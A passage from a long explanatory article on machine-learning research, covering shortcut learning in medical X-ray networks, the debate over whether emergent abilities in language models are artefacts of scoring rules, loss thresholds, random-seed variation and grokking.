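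The retraining experiment supports this reply more strongly than any argument about words. The two test models trained on the same text, but the larger one scored 24.0 and the smaller one 12.5. The larger one still scored 22.2 when the researchers trained it without the translations. It saw the same translations as the smaller model or fewer, so exposure to them can't explain why it scored higher.

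Still, calling the difference "a matter of degree" means little unless someone measures the degree. Comparing languages can't measure it, because languages with more text on the web also have more translations. Across PaLM's 44 languages, the correlation between the amount of text and the number of translations was 0.94. If PaLM translates French better than Gujarati, the cause could be the additional text or the additional translations. Only retraining can separate these causes, and few people outside the large companies have the data and computers to do it.

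### Race in X-rays

A model can learn the wrong pattern even when its training data contains the right kind of example. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper about chest X-rays, defines shortcut learning as using chance or indirect correlations in the data instead of the disease itself. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites a documented case in which networks trained to find collapsed lungs responded to chest drains. Drains and collapsed lungs often appear together because doctors insert a drain to treat the condition. A network that relies on drains would do well in a test on such images but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

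A shortcut is harder to identify when nobody knows what the legitimate evidence would be. Neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists can't. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint, described the experiments in detail, and the same team later published the result in a journal as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The team used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one.

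The researchers trained networks on three American collections of chest X-rays from more than 240,000 patients. The networks recognised Black patients with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. The ability was surprising, but the researchers had specified it by training the networks to predict race.

Another experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is closer to an unspecified ability. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with one trained to recognise race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients. Training to detect disease had therefore left a good deal of information about race in the network, and they worry that a diagnostic system could use this information without doctors noticing.

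### Beer and refried beans

Two years later, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients in a large American arthritis study avoided beer or refried beans. Murphy reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Both are well below the figures for race but better than chance.

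*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, explains that the networks relied on cues such as differences between X-ray machines and the markers that clinics put on images. A related paper by Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinical centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict the outcome.

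In an invented example with two clinics of equal size, 63% of patients at one clinic avoid refried beans, compared with 37% at the other. A network that ignored the knee and used only the clinic to make its predictions would have an AUROC of exactly 0.63. Predictions about beer drinking could also use real anatomy, since men and women differ in their bones and, on average, in how much beer they drink. That would still not mean that beer leaves a trace in the knee.

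No one believes this result, but the same error could go unnoticed in a study with a more plausible one. If the same networks had predicted future knee pain with an AUROC of 0.73, many readers would have accepted that the networks had found an early sign of disease. Testing on new patients from the same clinics would not have exposed the mistake, because the new images would come from the same machines and contain the same markers. This error can affect predictions of any trait that varies between clinics, machines or years, which includes most traits that interest doctors.

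Two common safeguards also failed. The first was heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Hill's team obtained heat maps for refried beans too, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls them spurious. A heat map of the knee can look medically plausible even when the prediction has no medical basis. The team also tried to remove the sources of bias, but had little success because a network that lost one clue learned to use another. It could even learn to predict the year in which a clinic took the X-ray. Hill concluded that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns.

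### The checks that the race result passed

The race study meets much of that burden. Banerjee and colleagues tested each chest X-ray network on the collections from the other hospitals, where a clue specific to one machine or clinic should have stopped working. They also tested the obvious explanations one by one. These are the results for Black patients:

| What the model received | AUROC |
|---|---|
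| X-rays from the hospitals it trained on | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Only the patient's body mass index | 0.55 |
| Only the list of diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| X-rays with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and blacked out one at a time to check whether the networks were relying on a label in the corner of the image. The AUROC for telling white patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. Most single squares were nearly enough on their own to make the distinction. The networks could still make it when the images were filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays.

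A shortcut of the kind in the knee study is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, but some doubts remain. The researchers tested body mass index, diagnoses and bone density separately, and they accept that a combination of several weak clues might explain the result. All the hospitals were American, so they could share some difference in how staff treat or image patients. Performance also fell more in the other tests at new hospitals. It dropped from 0.96 to 0.87 in one collection of chest CT scans and 0.90 in another, and to as low as 0.89 for Asian patients' chest X-rays.

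A similar claim failed the same check. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex well at other institutions, as expected, since hearts differ with both. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers traced these predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. Race may show in chest X-rays but not in heart ultrasound, or the X-ray networks may also infer race from other characteristics, in a way that happens to work across American hospitals. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

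A more direct test, and one of the methods *RoentMod* lists, is to edit one feature of an image and see whether the network's answer changes. Li and colleagues ran a similar test inside Othello-GPT, and the decoy mutations served the same purpose for chatbots reading proteins. But researchers have to know which feature to edit, and Banerjee and colleagues could not find one that explained how the networks recognised race.

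## How a scoring rule can create a sudden jump

Training data can explain why a model has an ability, but not why smaller models trained on the same data seem to lack it. As models get larger, some test scores stay near chance and then rise sharply. Part of this pattern can come from how researchers score the answers.

### The list of 137 abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They say nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted published test scores against the computation used to train each model, and trained no models themselves. Their main graphs cover OpenAI's GPT-3 and four families from Google and DeepMind: LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

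One graph shows an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. GPT-3's score stays close to zero while the training computation grows about fiftyfold, then rises at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's score stays flat for longer and rises at 68 billion. Other tasks have similar curves:

| Task | First model clearly above chance | Next smaller model in its family |
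|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 7.1 billion |
| Questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 7.1 billion |
| Directions and similar concepts in a grid made of text | GPT-3, 175 billion | 13 billion |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 62 billion |

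In every row but the first, the larger model is at least eight times the size of the smaller one, so a steady improvement between the two sizes would look the same as a sudden jump.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the task in the last row, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and more computation. This is a good reason not to treat a failure at one size as permanent, however steep the curve is.

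Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. Fine-tuning on written instructions lowered scores for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them for models with 68 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering began to help at around 100 billion parameters.

The often-quoted total of emergent abilities comes from Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, 7 other tasks and 12 techniques. The total makes the phenomenon look more varied than it is, because the 51 MMLU entries are all subjects in a single multiple-choice exam.

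Two of the researchers classified the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, without a numerical cut-off for "near chance". They judged 67 of the 210 tasks emergent and 58 smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. On 40 of the emergent tasks, the first model to beat chance was either the largest GPT-3 or the largest PaLM, each again much larger than the next size down.

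The model size at which an ability appears is also not fixed for a given task. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

### Why long answers hide progress

Wei and colleagues warned that exact match, which accepts an answer only if every symbol is right, could make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expressed this idea as a formula and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

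The derivation starts from the scaling law, under which the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as a model grows. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability of the right token,

p = e^(−ℓ).

Now suppose that the right answer has L tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability

exact match ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L = e^(−Lℓ).

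A score that counts mistakes behaves differently. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two scores for an answer of ten symbols and adds exact match for an answer of three:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Wrong symbols out of ten, on average | All ten right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 13% |
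| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 86% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five mistakes but adds only 11 points to the ten-symbol score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 removes half a mistake on average and adds 25 points. A researcher who looks only at exact match will see little change while most of the mistakes disappear.

The same thing happens along a scaling law. Suppose the loss per symbol is 0.69 for a model with 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Exact-match accuracy on ten symbols is then 0.1% at 1 billion parameters, 3% at 10 billion, 18% at 100 billion and 42% at 1 trillion. The loss falls steadily, but someone looking at a graph of exact-match accuracy might well conclude that the ability appears somewhere after 10 billion parameters.

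Because L only multiplies the loss in the formula, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. The curve rises steeply only if the loss falls quickly as models grow. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition went from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. According to the formula, the loss on the whole answer must have fallen from −ln 0.08, or 2.5, to −ln 0.80, or 0.22. That is an elevenfold drop for a thirteenfold increase in size, much faster than a model's overall loss falls. So exact match can explain why the early progress was invisible, but not why GPT-3 improved so fast at addition.

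Multiple-choice tests also hide progress. The usual score gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.30 to 0.49, the model still scores 0, but at 0.51 it scores 1. The Brier score avoids this jump by measuring the squared distance between the right option's probability, p, and 1. This distance, (1 − p)², only falls from 0.26 to 0.24 as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

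In *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM), Schaeffer compares such thresholds to judging basketball players by whether they make 90% of their shots. If one player in a hundred does and the rest fall just short, only 1% of players pass, although the average player makes about 88% of their shots.

### When the symbols are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues state that the independence assumption and the assumption that every symbol is equally hard are both false. They use the formula as an approximation. Its results can be too high or too low.

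If some questions are easier than others, the exact-match score will be higher than the formula predicts. Suppose each answer has ten symbols, and a model gets every symbol right on half the questions and each symbol right with probability 0.8 on the rest. It gets 90% of the symbols right on average, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 35%. The actual score is about 55%, because the mistakes are concentrated in half the questions.

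If one symbol is much harder than the others, exact match will be lower. Suppose a model gets nine of the ten symbols right with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.1. It again gets about 90% of the symbols right on average, but only 9% of the answers. *LEAD* (2026) describes this problem in long puzzles. A model that is consistently wrong about a single step almost never finishes the puzzle, even if it tries many times and takes the most common answer.

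This second case also weakens the argument for partial credit. If the model learned to carry a digit, its probability of getting the tenth symbol right might jump from 0.1 to 0.9. Exact match would then rise from 9% to 82%, but the average share of correct symbols would rise only from 90% to 98%, making an abrupt change in the model look minor.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the models had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns even the best of them got the whole sequence right less than half the time. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have got all 15 right 86% of the time. When the researchers inserted wrong totals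 into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

Ord reports the opposite pattern for AI agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Their chance of failing at any moment tends to fall as a task continues, so assuming a constant failure rate underestimates their success on long tasks. The two findings may be compatible. Agents that get far into a task are disproportionately those working on something easy for them, so the average failure rate can fall even if no individual agent becomes more reliable.

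### When the test is too short

The table's first row has another implication. A model that gets ten symbols right once in about 1,000 attempts has some ability, but a short test will probably miss it. The chance that such a model gets every question wrong on a 100-question test is

(1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.90.

A model that gets each symbol right with probability 0.5 would therefore score zero on the 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The test would need about 3,000 questions for the model to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. Raising the probability to 0.6 would make the model about six times as likely to get a whole answer right, but it would still score zero on the 100-question test more often than not.

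Zeros are especially misleading on a graph because they look like an absence of the ability, and several in a row look like a lack of progress. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, since a test can't measure success rates much smaller than one divided by the number of questions. Some BIG-Bench tasks have very few questions. One of the six that Wei and colleagues examined most closely has only 32, so a single answer moves the score by about three percentage points.

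### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased.

They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. If the right answer is 4,813 and the model writes 4,713, the distance is one. The models improved gradually with size on this measure. The team also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, more often than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, even though its assumptions are false.

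This is strong evidence that the zeros were misleading, but weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the second largest.

For the second test they turned to BIG-Bench as a whole. If jumps come from the scoring, they should cluster in particular metrics instead of appearing under every reasonable one. To search for them, the team used a formula from the BIG-Bench project:

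score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes),

with a plus sign if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 40/10 = 4, while results of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 40 give 40/1 = 40. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In the hand-made list from Wei, more than 92% of the jumps occurred under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score.

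The 92% figure is less conclusive than it seems because a benchmark uses some metrics more often than others. Several of the 39 are specialised measures of things like gender bias. A metric that applies to only one task has one chance to show a jump, so the most common metrics would have the most jumps even if scoring didn't cause the jumps.

In a more convincing, direct comparison, the team took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. The team used LaMDA because its outputs were available through BIG-Bench.

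They also suspect that chance produced some of the reported jumps, since anyone who looks through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find a few odd curves. They count about a million combinations. Their own figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough that chance could produce some of the jumps.

Their third test ran the argument in reverse. Nobody they knew of had reported sudden abilities in image networks, so they tried to produce some by changing only the score:

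- **Compressing photographs.** They trained small networks to squeeze an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the result stayed near zero and then rose steeply.
- **Reading handwritten digits.** Accuracy on single digits improved steadily. The team then gave credit only when a network classified a whole group of unrelated digits correctly, and a jump appeared.
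- **Recognising characters from many alphabets.** Transformers improved gradually on single characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to get three in a row right.

The digit experiment is the clearest of these, because no one would say that a network acquires a new ability when it can read ten unrelated digits instead of one. The experiments prove that a scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model, so the rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA matters more.

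### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

In 2023, Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is wrong even though it may be closer than −2.591, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda answers that schools don't mark people this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because one slip doesn't show that the pupil can't do arithmetic.

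Wei is right that a shopkeeper gains nothing from a bill with nine correct digits out of ten, so a steep rise in exact match can be a real and sudden change in usefulness. But it doesn't show that the model itself changed suddenly, although comparisons with freezing water suggest that it did. To learn whether the model changed gradually, researchers need a measure that detects small changes, even ones that don't matter to users.

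Wei also answers two objections to the graphs themselves. The first is that their logarithmic horizontal axis creates the jump. He redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. The second is that models of intermediate sizes would reveal a smooth curve. He largely accepts this, but points out that a smooth rise after a flat stretch would still surprise anyone who had seen only the flat stretch.

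### Jumps that partial credit did not remove

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already examined the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss improved among small models whose ordinary scores were still near chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because the small models were making progress that the ordinary scores did not show.

But not all the loss curves were smooth. In one task, the model had to convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the notation that dictionaries use for pronunciation. Wei points to a large kink in the loss curve for this task that breaks the earlier trend. The formula can't explain this kink because it assumes a smooth loss.

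Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and found sharp rises under all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results together, so an answer with no matching run of four words scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. In their simulations, ROUGE also dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. Scores can therefore change abruptly even under a metric that gives partial credit, but this doesn't explain the kink in the loss.

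Some scores also fall before they rise. Wei cites tasks on which several successively larger models do worse, until a still larger one suddenly does much better. The formula can't produce this pattern, because p^L can't fall while p is rising. A mixture of question types might. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows how an average can stagnate and then climb if models get worse at the easy questions while improving at the hard ones.

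Wei's remaining example of a qualitative change is weaker. Writing out the reasoning first hurts small models and helps large ones, but two smooth accuracy curves can produce this reversal by crossing. If accuracy with written reasoning starts lower than accuracy without it and rises a little faster, the benefit will turn from negative to positive at some model size without a jump in either curve.

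Other researchers also doubt that scoring fully explains sudden jumps. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic says that the literature still contains jumps under continuous metrics and in tasks with only one step. Zhao thinks that scoring and a real change in the model can both contribute at once. A model might slowly acquire several skills, combine them into a new internal mechanism, and then reach the pass mark on a strict test.

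### Explaining a jump is easier than forecasting it

Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after the jumps in arithmetic were known. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in the sense that the work doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

In December 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related argument on the blog Windows on Theory. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short period. Measuring the height of the jumps shows the progress, and anyone who knows the height of the hurdle can estimate when the athlete will clear it.

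People often don't know how capable a model must be to complete a task. Many useful tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to complete a chain of steps without a serious mistake. The steps in addition are obvious, but people may not know the steps in a mathematical proof or a large program until someone has completed it, so they can't measure a model's success rate on each one. Barak concludes that even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, developers may not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't.

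The formula also magnifies small errors in p. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a developer predicts a success rate of 0.95 per step, but the true rate is 0.93. The predicted score is 7.7%, almost three times the real score of 2.7%.

Wei agrees that a smooth metric that could predict exact match would be very valuable, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. He wrote that GPT-4's developers had predicted its loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but that other behaviours couldn't be predicted even from models trained with half as much.

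Schaeffer and colleagues claim less about forecasting than their critics sometimes suggest. They recommend continuous metrics as "probably better" for this purpose, and large test sets for anyone who prefers exact match. They don't offer a method for predicting when models will become able to do a given task.

### What the word "mirage" covers

The title of their paper is a question. In May 2023 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published a news article with the headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, which is a statement, and readers could easily take it to mean that the abilities themselves are unreal.

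The paper uses "emergent" only for abilities that change sharply and unpredictably with scale. It explicitly allows that language models may have such abilities, and claims only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages".

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim, presenting it almost as a general rule that the underlying measures follow a smooth and predictable power law. Schaeffer and colleagues showed smooth improvement for two arithmetic tasks in GPT-3 and some multiple-choice tasks in LaMDA, but they could not examine the outputs of PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. PaLM alone accounts for 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list.

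The choice of scoring rule doesn't affect whether the abilities exist. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody in the dispute denies that large models can do things smaller ones can't, including tasks no one trained them for. The largest GPT-3 got most three-digit additions right even under exact match, the strictest of these scores. Edit distance makes the improvement across model sizes look gradual, but addition still wasn't a training goal.

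## Sudden changes that remain under smoother scores

If the scoring rule causes a jump, a score that gives partial credit should remove it. Such scores removed the jumps on two arithmetic tasks for GPT-3 and some multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA. But several research groups have since found sudden changes in continuous quantities, such as the loss or the probability of the right answer.

### A threshold in the loss

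Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. A small model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more data. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks at regular intervals during training. On each task, models of all three sizes scored nearly the same at a given loss.

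On eight of the tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. These four were the exam collection MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. If η is the threshold, the pattern is

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

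where f rises as the loss L falls. The scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve has a sharp bend in it rather than a leap.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. It stayed at chance until about the same loss, which is strong evidence against the scoring explanation for these tests. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not real progress. In its full form, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, and lower is better. Suppose each of four options is right equally often, and a model always gives the first one a probability of 1. It scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores

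0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The second score is half the first, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. On both exams, the models scored no higher than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened when Schaeffer's team rescored LaMDA. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four rescored tasks, which would mean that the smooth curve among the smaller models showed no real ability. Their estimate depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team adjusted the scores for the number of answer options. If the guess is right, the estimate weakens some of the best evidence for the scoring explanation.

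The team scored the word problems only by exact match, which could have hidden earlier progress. All the loss thresholds come from one family of models, because the open models the team also examined were too weak or lacked published results from mid-training. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Still, a loss threshold explains why an ability does not appear at a fixed model size. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

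It is less clear what the models learn at the threshold. To answer an MMLU question, a model must know the subject and give its answer in the right format, by choosing a letter. A model might know that Paris is the capital of France but fail to connect "Paris" with "B". Other researchers have attributed the jump on MMLU to learning this format. If they are right, the change is real but involves one skill instead of 57 subjects. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reading comprehension test in Du's experiment had a similar format and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the results differ because the exam questions are harder.

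### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat because two opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave six multiple-choice tests to 56 language models. They sorted the questions in each test by how well the weaker models did on them, as measured by a Brier score. This score is based on the probability that a model gives to the right option, as a share of the total it gives to all the listed options.

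As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. If the score on easy questions goes from 60 to 70 while the score on hard ones goes from 20 to 10, the average stays at 40. The average began to climb steeply only when both groups were improving.

Their version of the Brier score removed the apparent jump on a Persian question-answering test, but sharp rises remained on MMLU and an arithmetic test. The scoring method can therefore explain some jumps but not others, even when the models and researchers are the same.

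Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions often contain a trap. For example, one question asks where heat does *not* flow from. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "not", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that can answer the plain question but misses the negation does worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, a known pattern in which medium-sized networks fit the noise in their training data and do worse than both smaller and larger ones. They did not test either explanation by training models.

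Part of the pattern could come from the sorting. The smallest models may give all the options similar probabilities, while slightly larger ones favour some options more strongly, whether or not those are right. A question counts as easy if the favoured option happens to be right. Scores on "easy" questions would then rise at first, and scores on "hard" ones would fall, even if the models had no relevant knowledge. One of the easy examples asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models gave the four options, in order, probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, so they may just have had a bias towards the first option.

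### The same model from different random seeds

A random seed determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Training a large model is expensive, so most published curves show one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times to find out how much the seed matters.

In their main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. The researchers trained 200 models of each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. An invented example shows how this affects a graph. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero:

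| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model of each size will most likely see scores of zero, zero, 90% and 90%, and report a sudden jump, which exaggerates the importance of one particular size. Averaging many runs produces a graph of steady improvement, but makes it hard to see that hardly any individual model has an intermediate score. In a similar experiment with counting, one seed produced a sharp jump across model sizes and another produced an almost straight line.

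The results still formed two groups under a continuous score. Because a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these values over the answers. The scoring explanation predicts a smooth spread on this measure, so it fails for this task.

The results also suggest that an ability can arise at a smaller size than the one where a graph jumps. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, when the models had three layers or when each layer had two attention heads, but the most common score jumped only at larger sizes. A researcher with only one run per size would therefore overestimate the size the ability requires.

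Random seeds may also explain why some scores fall before they rise, which the exact-match formula can't explain. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the researchers made the networks wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

Because training large language models from scratch 80 times was too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions from MMLU, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing.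 Above a 20% share, all the models scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level when the questions made up only 10% of the text.

The models' losses on the exam questions also fell into separate groups, including some among the weakest models that didn't show up in accuracy. Their losses on the training text formed a single group, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the split. But these were repaired models that kept most of their original parameters, and they trained directly on the exam format. The experiment makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that large models trained from scratch vary in this way.

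### Grokking

A network of fixed size can also change abruptly during training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this in transformers with about 400,000 parameters. The networks had to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn how the numbers were related only from the table entries they were trained on.

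In the best-known run, the network trained on half of a division table and got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. It had very little success on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of those right.

The delay was longer when the network had less data. In a related task, when the network trained on about 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the delay by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, performance on training examples and new ones rose together. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised the training examples, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

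Exact-match scoring can't be the cause of the sudden change, because each answer is one symbol, not a long string that must all be correct. The loss on new examples didn't reveal progress either, since it rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found gradual progress by looking inside a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It began to generalise after about 10,000 passes through the data. The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer c the score

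score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and the sum runs over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (The real network gives the five terms somewhat different weights.)

Suppose the network has to add 100 and 50 modulo 113. The right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. For c = 37, each of the five terms is the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1, so the score is 5. For c = 38, the terms are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.0. A single frequency might not separate neighbouring answers clearly, but the sum of the five waves peaks at the right one.

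To check that the network uses this method, the researchers removed the five frequencies, and its performance dropped to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly. The researchers then measured how much of the method existed at each point in training, using the loss with only the five frequencies left in and the loss with only those five taken out. Both changed continuously before the network's accuracy on new examples jumped.

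Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the examples. It then gradually builds the circuit that does the rotations, while its memorised answers still interfere with its output on new pairs. Finally, weight decay removes the memorised answers. This training rule steadily shrinks the parameters, which tends to eliminate parts the network no longer needs. Accuracy on new pairs jumps in this last phase, after the network has already learned the general method.

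This partly supports the idea behind the scoring explanation, since gradual changes inside the network produced a sudden change in its behaviour. But a smoother score for the network's answers would not have revealed those gradual changes, because the researchers had to analyze the inner workings of a trained network to learn which five frequencies to measure.

Their account may not cover every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking only when they used weight decay or a similar pressure towards simpler solutions. Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped networks generalise, but their best-known run did not use it. Something else must have favoured the general method in that run, perhaps the randomness of training on small batches.

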